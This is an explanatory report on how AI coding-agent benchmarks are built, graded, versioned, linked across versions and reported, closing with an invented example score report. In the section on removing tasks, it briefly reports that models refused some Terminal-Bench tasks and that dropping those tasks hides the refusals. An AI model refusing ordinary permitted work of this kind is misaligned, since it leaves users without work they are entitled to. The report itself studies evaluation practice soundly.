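Each task ran in two kinds of environment. In one, the agent could see everything that an employee in that job could see, which was 775 files for some jobs. In the other, it saw only what an expert had picked out for the task, a median of nine files. The instructions, grading criteria and budget stayed the same. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 192 runs between them:

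| | Expert's selection | Everything the employee sees |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The 8.7-point difference in criteria met has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points, which is wide because there were only eight tasks. Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both environments, so the hundreds of irrelevant files seem to have lowered scores only by making the evidence harder to find.

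Hua and Lian checked this by calculation. In the full company, agents met 84.2% of the criteria when they had read the evidence and about 23% when they hadn't. If they had found it as often as they did in the experts' selections, they would have met

0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23% ≈ 78%

of the criteria, slightly more than they actually met with the selections. The difference in finding evidence is therefore large enough to explain the whole gap. The calculation assumes that the criteria whose evidence agents missed were otherwise no harder than the rest. If they were harder, better searching would have gained less.

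The result resembles the first SWE-bench experiments, in which giving Claude 2 only the files it needed more than doubled its score. The effect was much smaller in 2026, but it still changed comparisons between models. Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points in the full company and by 7.7 when both were given only the files experts had selected. A benchmark that supplies only the relevant files would therefore miss about half of Opus's lead, the part that came from being better at finding them.

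An expert's selection of files can also make a task harder. On a task called validation defense, agents scored 13 points lower with the selected files, although they read the listed evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that the agents needed to interpret it. Switching between the two experts' selections for the same task changed the score by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst models. Both experts had over ten years of experience, so the scores varied even between reasonable selections.

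### Objections to strict graders

Strict graders rely on judgments that other experts might not share. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, a high rate of disagreement for a standard meant to separate good work from bad.

In one of FrontierCode's own examples, the task is to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails a blocker and scores zero. Lu and colleagues argue that the code will break if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output. This is a fair concern, and many reviewers would ask for the change, but it's less obvious that they would consider the patch worthless when a deduction would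 have recorded the fault just as well.

FrontierCode's makers test their rubrics. Each author tries to pass the rubric with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference to check that the rubric accepts it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the rubric ranks them correctly. A human baseline of the kind METR used would help most. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found overlooked cases in the original. Some of the merged human changes would therefore probably fail the rubric, and "mergeable" may be a stricter standard in FrontierCode than in the projects themselves.

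Models used as graders also make errors. Hua and Lian's experts agreed with the grading model on 93.8% of 240 sampled verdicts. In *CoworkerBench*, agreement was 93.6% on most checks but only 81.7% on those about keeping confidences, and the model's errors were too lenient. The direction of the errors matters more when a submission must meet every criterion to pass. If a grader wrongly fails 6% of good work on each of ten required criteria, it will reject about 46% of perfect submissions (1 − 0.94¹⁰). A grader that instead wrongly passes 6% of bad work on each criterion would reject no perfect submissions and would pass only about 6% of those with a single fault.

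A model used as a judge may also give higher ratings to work that resembles its own. Senior SWE-Bench averages the ratings of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI hold the first nine places for tasteful solves. Gemini 4 Argon is fifth on basic solves and tenth on tasteful ones. The leaderboard can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's models write better code or the judges favor a familiar style. Snorkel AI says it calibrated the judges against human reviewers. Hua and Lian looked for such favoritism in their grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no sign of it.

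Vrdoljak and colleagues avoid most of this risk by limiting what models grade. Only ten of their 100 tasks have a criterion graded by a model, and these criteria make up 0.85% of the total weight. The drawback is that their grader assesses readability and design less fully, since these are hard to test by running code.

The most serious objection is that agents lose credit for criteria nobody told them about. Cognition deliberately includes such criteria under "thoroughness", which covers things an agent should infer, such as the need to fix the same bug in neighboring code that the user didn't mention. Cognition argues that users increasingly want agents to work from informal requests without repeated corrections. Snorkel AI also tests for important project conventions that the instructions leave out.

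Vrdoljak and colleagues give a more explicit rule. They allow difficulty that comes from conventions an agent can discover in the repository, but forbid tasks that depend on facts found nowhere in it or on a single acceptable implementation that the prompt doesn't signal. By that rule, testing for a second copy of a bug is fair, because a careful agent can find it. The `LOG_WARNING` blocker is harder to classify, because it is fair only if the project's existing code, and not just the maintainer's preference, shows that multi-line messages go through one call.

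## Versioned benchmarks and rules for comparable scores, 2026

Repairing a benchmark makes its older scores harder to compare with new ones. When Scale AI removed some outdated tests from SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, it kept the benchmark's name, so scores from before and after the change look like results of the same test. In August 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench introduced version numbers that show which old results are still valid.

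### Which changes need new runs

Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed the conditions for every task. The maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare memory, processor cores and time, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. With the new limit of eight hours per task, frontier models rarely or never run out of time, according to Terminal-Bench. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes reached the limits on time and output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, so Sonnet 5's score may still partly reflect the limit on output length.

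Each version now has three numbers, and the one that changes shows what to do with old results:

| Change | What changed | Old results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | Tasks, instructions, tools or resources | Rerun the agent | A task gets more memory because its build kept crashing |
| 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Only the grader | Grade the old work again | A test stops requiring a function name that the instructions never gave |
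| 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Neither | Reuse | The maintainers correct the documentation |

The middle row works because hidden tests run after the agent has finished, so changing them can't affect what the agent did. But evaluators can regrade an attempt only if they kept the files it produced, and many keep only the verdict. The earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed some of the environments in 2.0, so under these rules it would have been version 3.0.

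Two of the classifications are debatable. The maintainers say that removing a task requires new runs, but if nothing else has changed, anyone with per-task results can leave out the removed tasks and recalculate the score. They also let evaluators reuse old results after a change that "pins" outside software to one version, which is safe only if the older agents worked with that version. Twelve tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had stopped working properly because something outside the benchmark changed, so old results for such tasks could come from before or after the change.

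### Removing tasks that every model solves

Of the eight removed tasks, two were too easy, two had public solutions, two were ones that models refused to do, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The maintainers call a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts. This rule is strict enough that it seldom removes a task that still separates the models. If eight models each had a 95% chance of solving a task on each attempt, all 40 attempts would succeed only 13% of the time.

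Removing saturated tasks lowers scores. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks and the maintainers remove *r* tasks that it always solves, then

fall = *r*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − *r*)

Weaker agents fall further, which widens the gaps. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks and loses 20 of them:

| | 80 tasks | 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 solved, 75.0% | 40 solved, 66.7% |
| Agent B | 50 solved, 62.5% | 30 solved, 50.0% |
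| A's lead | 12.5 points | 16.7 points |

A's lead looks more convincing on the smaller set, but the evidence for it is no stronger. The two agents disagree on the same tasks as before, so a paired test gives the same result. The maintainers save money, which they can spend on harder tasks. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the related point that a benchmark best distinguishes models whose ability is close to the difficulty of its tasks. Covering a wide range of difficulty leaves few tasks at each level, which makes the results noisier.

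Easy tasks can still distinguish between small or older models, and they would show if a new model had become worse at something basic.

Removing a task because models refuse it raises the scores of the models that refused. It also hides those refusals from customers with that kind of work, who would want to know about them. Version 4.0 also repaired 19 tasks and loosened limits, so the difference between a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 has no single explanation.

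### Freezing, updating or reporting both

Freezing a benchmark keeps its series of scores unbroken, but its faults remain, and the meaning of the scores gradually changes as the answers spread online. OpenAI responded to such problems in SWE-bench Verified by recommending a different benchmark instead of a corrected version.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends publishing two scores when part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, one for the full set and one for the cleaner part. This preserves the old series of scores and needs no new runs, because the second score uses a subset of the same results. However, it requires a public list of the faulty tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its verdict on each task.

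The missing list of faulty tasks matters more for some models than for others. OpenAI's audit of Verified implies 82 faulty tasks, which leaves 418. In one series of tests by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so its score on the 418 must be between 96.4% and 100%. GPT-5 solved 345, so its score could be anywhere from 62.9%, if it passed every faulty task, to 82.5%, if it passed none.

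Reporting two scores costs more when the maintainers repair tasks instead of removing them, because agents then have to attempt both versions. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions for Terminal-Bench 2.1. A cheaper compromise is to update the benchmark, give it a new version number and rerun only a few agents on both versions. Their results can then link the old scores to the new ones.

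### Putting two versions on one scale

The standard method for linking comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. The Rasch model gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

An agent has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on a task one unit easier, and a 27% chance on a task one unit harder. In terms of odds, the formula is simpler:

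odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty)

If agent B has three times agent A's odds of solving one task, it therefore has three times A's odds on every task. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls this property "test-free measurement". Another special property is that an agent's ability estimate depends only on how many of the tasks it solves. Two agents that each solve 40 of the same 60 tasks get the same estimate, whichever 40 they solved.

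Suppose A attempted only version 1 of a benchmark and B attempted only version 2. Each version has 60 tasks, of which 40 appear in both. To keep the arithmetic short, tasks within each group are equally hard. Predictions are in italics:

| Tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 only in version 1 | 18 solved | *19.3 solved* |
| 40 in both versions | 20 solved | 30 solved |
| 20 only in version 2 | *2.5 solved* | 6 solved |
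| Score on version 1 | 63.3% | *82.1%* |
| Score on version 2 | *37.5%* | 60.0% |

B is clearly ahead on both versions, even though the published scores would be 63.3% for A and 60.0% for B. On the shared tasks, A's odds of success are 1 (20 solved, 20 failed) and B's are 3 (30 solved, 10 failed). A's odds on the old easy tasks are 9, so B's should be 27, or a 96.4% chance of solving each one. B's odds on the new hard tasks are 3/7, so A's should be 1/7, or a 12.5% chance.

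Scores on two versions of a benchmark can be compared using agents tested on both, instead of tasks common to both. If agent C scores 80% on the old version (odds of 4) and 50% on the new one (odds of 1), its odds of success are four times as high on the old version. Agent D, which scored 60% on the new version (odds of 1.5), should then have odds of 6 on the old one, or a score of about 86%. This method treats each version as a single task, so it is only a rough approximation when the tasks within a version vary in difficulty.

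The Rasch model describes existing results on SWE-bench Verified quite well. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes the results of 134 agents on all 500 tasks. The lab fitted the model to 80% of these 67,000 verdicts and predicted the rest. Given one success and one failure from the hidden 20%, the model assigned the success a higher probability about 94% of the time. Linking two versions of a benchmark is harder, because the old agents have no results on the new tasks when a new version comes out. In the lab's test, the hidden verdicts were scattered over the table, so the model usually had plenty of other results for that agent and for that task.

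### Epoch AI's index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used shared models to link whole benchmarks. They added a slope to the formula:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is smaller when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. A new benchmark has two unknowns, *α* and *D*, so at least two models with known capabilities have to attempt it. The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the formula estimates the rest.

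The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A 10-point lead on the index is therefore half the gap between those two models, not 10 percentage points on any benchmark.

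The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and FrontierCode. Epoch AI enters the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, as separate benchmarks. If a model has scores on both, only its score on the corrected version counts. No model therefore contributes scores to both versions, and they are linked only through other benchmarks that their models have in common.

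### When linking fails

Too little overlap is the most common problem. In the example with agents A and B, B's estimated odds on the 40 shared tasks are three times A's, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 7.7 times. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect these benchmarks with the public data, so Anthropic's internal index values aren't comparable with the published ones.

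Scores from different benchmark versions can be compared on shared tasks only if those tasks have also stayed the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrated the resources for all its tasks, so a task may be harder or easier than the one with the same name in version 3.0. Only results from agents that ran on both versions can reliably link the two versions' scores.

Scores near 0% or 100% measure ability imprecisely. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, one more success changes the estimated ability almost nine times as much at 97% as at 50%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for a similar reason, since hardly any model has done well on them yet.

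The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead gives each model a score for each of four skills and weights the skills differently for each benchmark. This is more realistic but requires estimating more unknowns from the same benchmark scores.

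Memorized answers can cause the most error in the link between two versions, because the tasks they share have been public the longest. If B solved ten of its 30 solved shared tasks only from memory, A and B are equally able, but the link would still give B three times A's odds of solving each task, including tasks that nobody could have memorized.

Epoch AI's correction for known errors also has a weakness, because it assumes that nobody gets credit on a faulty problem. It rescales scores so that the highest possible score on a faulty benchmark becomes 100%. The original FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so a score of 40% there becomes 40/57, or about 70%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents do pass faulty tasks, the same correction would turn Claude Opus 5's 97.0% into 116%.

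The index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning efforts and hosts. This suits the goal of measuring the upper end of what a model can do, but it favors models that more people have tested. Many of the outside scores also come from different scaffolds. The index is useful for following progress over several years, but running two agents on the same tasks is a much better way to choose between them when their scores are similar.

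### What evaluators should disclose

Linking or comparing scores requires knowing how each one was produced. The main proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on different parts of that process.

Ganhotra argues that every benchmark leaderboard should come with an audit trail. The audit trail should show how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, how they checked for leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. Companies' private benchmarks should meet the same standard. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no information about the tasks or how it had checked them.

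For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) built shared software for testing agents and used it for 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They released every log so outsiders can check what an agent did. Surprisingly, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs.

The leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists the scaffold, cost and number of runs for each entry and provides the logs for download. But 31 of the 33 entries have only one run and therefore no error bar. For the other two, the page presents the range between two runs as a confidence interval. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24% in both runs, so its interval has zero width, even though the ordinary standard error for 24% on 50 tasks is 6 points.

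NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft calls for standard errors or confidence intervals and warns that internet access during a test is an especially consequential choice. It also recommends that evaluators document their settings, consider publishing results for each task, and limit their claims to what the test supports. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice.

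Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want to require repeated runs, along with tests that reword the instructions or make tools fail. In their study of 14 models, accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024 but reliability had improved only slightly. Their case is strongest for agents that work unsupervised. For comparing average scores, the draft's approach is reasonable because adding tasks often reduces the error more than adding attempts does.

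In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, recommended always grading every model the same way in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most each can do, but evaluators should then record every adjustment and its effect on the score. The document formally excludes agents and leaves scaffolds and environments to other guidance, including NIST's.

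### What developers actually report

Anthropic's scores for SWE-bench Verified show how often methods change between releases:

| Model | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 tasks, no planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same, average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning on, average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |

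Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had nearly the same scores, 80.9% and 80.8%, but they were tested under different conditions. If reasoning helped Opus 4.6 at all, it would have scored lower under the conditions used for Opus 4.5. Anthropic discloses these details, so readers can see that the scores are not directly comparable.

OpenAI was more consistent on Verified. From o3-mini onward, it used the same 477 tasks, and it averaged four trials when it gave details. For many of its other results, it hasn't stated the number of trials or how it ran the test. Google said little about its methods for Gemini 2.5 but has described them in a separate document for later models. For Gemini 3, it lists ten trials, the public API and three tools.

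Developers have also begun to mention memorized answers. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 both include footnotes about memorization on SWE-bench Pro. These footnotes help, but readers can't tell from them how much lower the scores would be without the affected tasks.

In a much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum output length. For agent benchmarks, every group lacked the evaluation plan and the limits. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a score, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outside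 evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. They describe entries in a shared database, which may lack settings that appear only in a system card's footnote. Anthropic, for example, does disclose some details about trials and reasoning effort. The 100% figure may also partly reflect a database field that nobody fills in. Even so, details found only in footnotes are of little use to anyone comparing hundreds of models.

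Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most scores can't be checked against a second party's result. Of the 181 groups with results from several organizations, 94 (51.9%) contained scores that differed by more than 5%. That threshold does not account for chance, which can easily produce such a gap on a 50-task benchmark.

Outside testing would help with both problems. Developers could give an independent evaluator access to a model a week before release, and the evaluator could test the model once in a standard scaffold and once in the developer's own. Until that becomes normal, a complete report from the developer is the best substitute.

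### A complete report of one score

The following report is for an invented model, Model N, on an invented benchmark, RepairBench. It would fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | RepairBench 3.1.0, 396 of 400 tasks. Four excluded because the reference fix failed on our machines. With them, the score would be between 70.5% and 71.5%. |
| Scaffold | Minimal command-line scaffold, version 1.4, code and prompts public. No tuning on these tasks. |
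| Model settings | High reasoning effort, temperature 1.0, at most 64,000 output tokens per response, developer's own API. |
| Resources | 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory guaranteed, kill limit 24 GB. We reran 11 attempts after infrastructure failures. |
| Limits | Three hours per attempt, no limit on turns or cost. 24 of 1,980 attempts ran out of time and count as failures unless their work passed. |
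| Access | Software packages only. No other internet access and no later version history. |
| Grader | Hidden tests from version 3.1.0, no judging model. Results for each task, final files and transcripts public. |
| Runs | Five, scoring 70.2% to 72.5%. Solved at least once: 80.3% of tasks. Solved every time: 62.1%. |
| Score | 71.2%, 95% interval 66.9% to 75.5%, allowing for the choice of tasks and clustered by repository. |
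| Paired difference | 3.3 points above Model M (95% interval 0.4 to 6.3), on the same tasks under the same conditions. Model M's attempts date from version 3.0.0, and we regraded them with the new tests. |
| Known faults | An audit found over-strict tests in 18 tasks, listed publicly. Score on the other 378: 73.2%. No check for memorized answers. |

A launch announcement has room for only one line, but that line can include the most important details and link to the rest: "71.2% ± 4.3 on RepairBench 3.1.0 (396 tasks, five runs, no internet access)".
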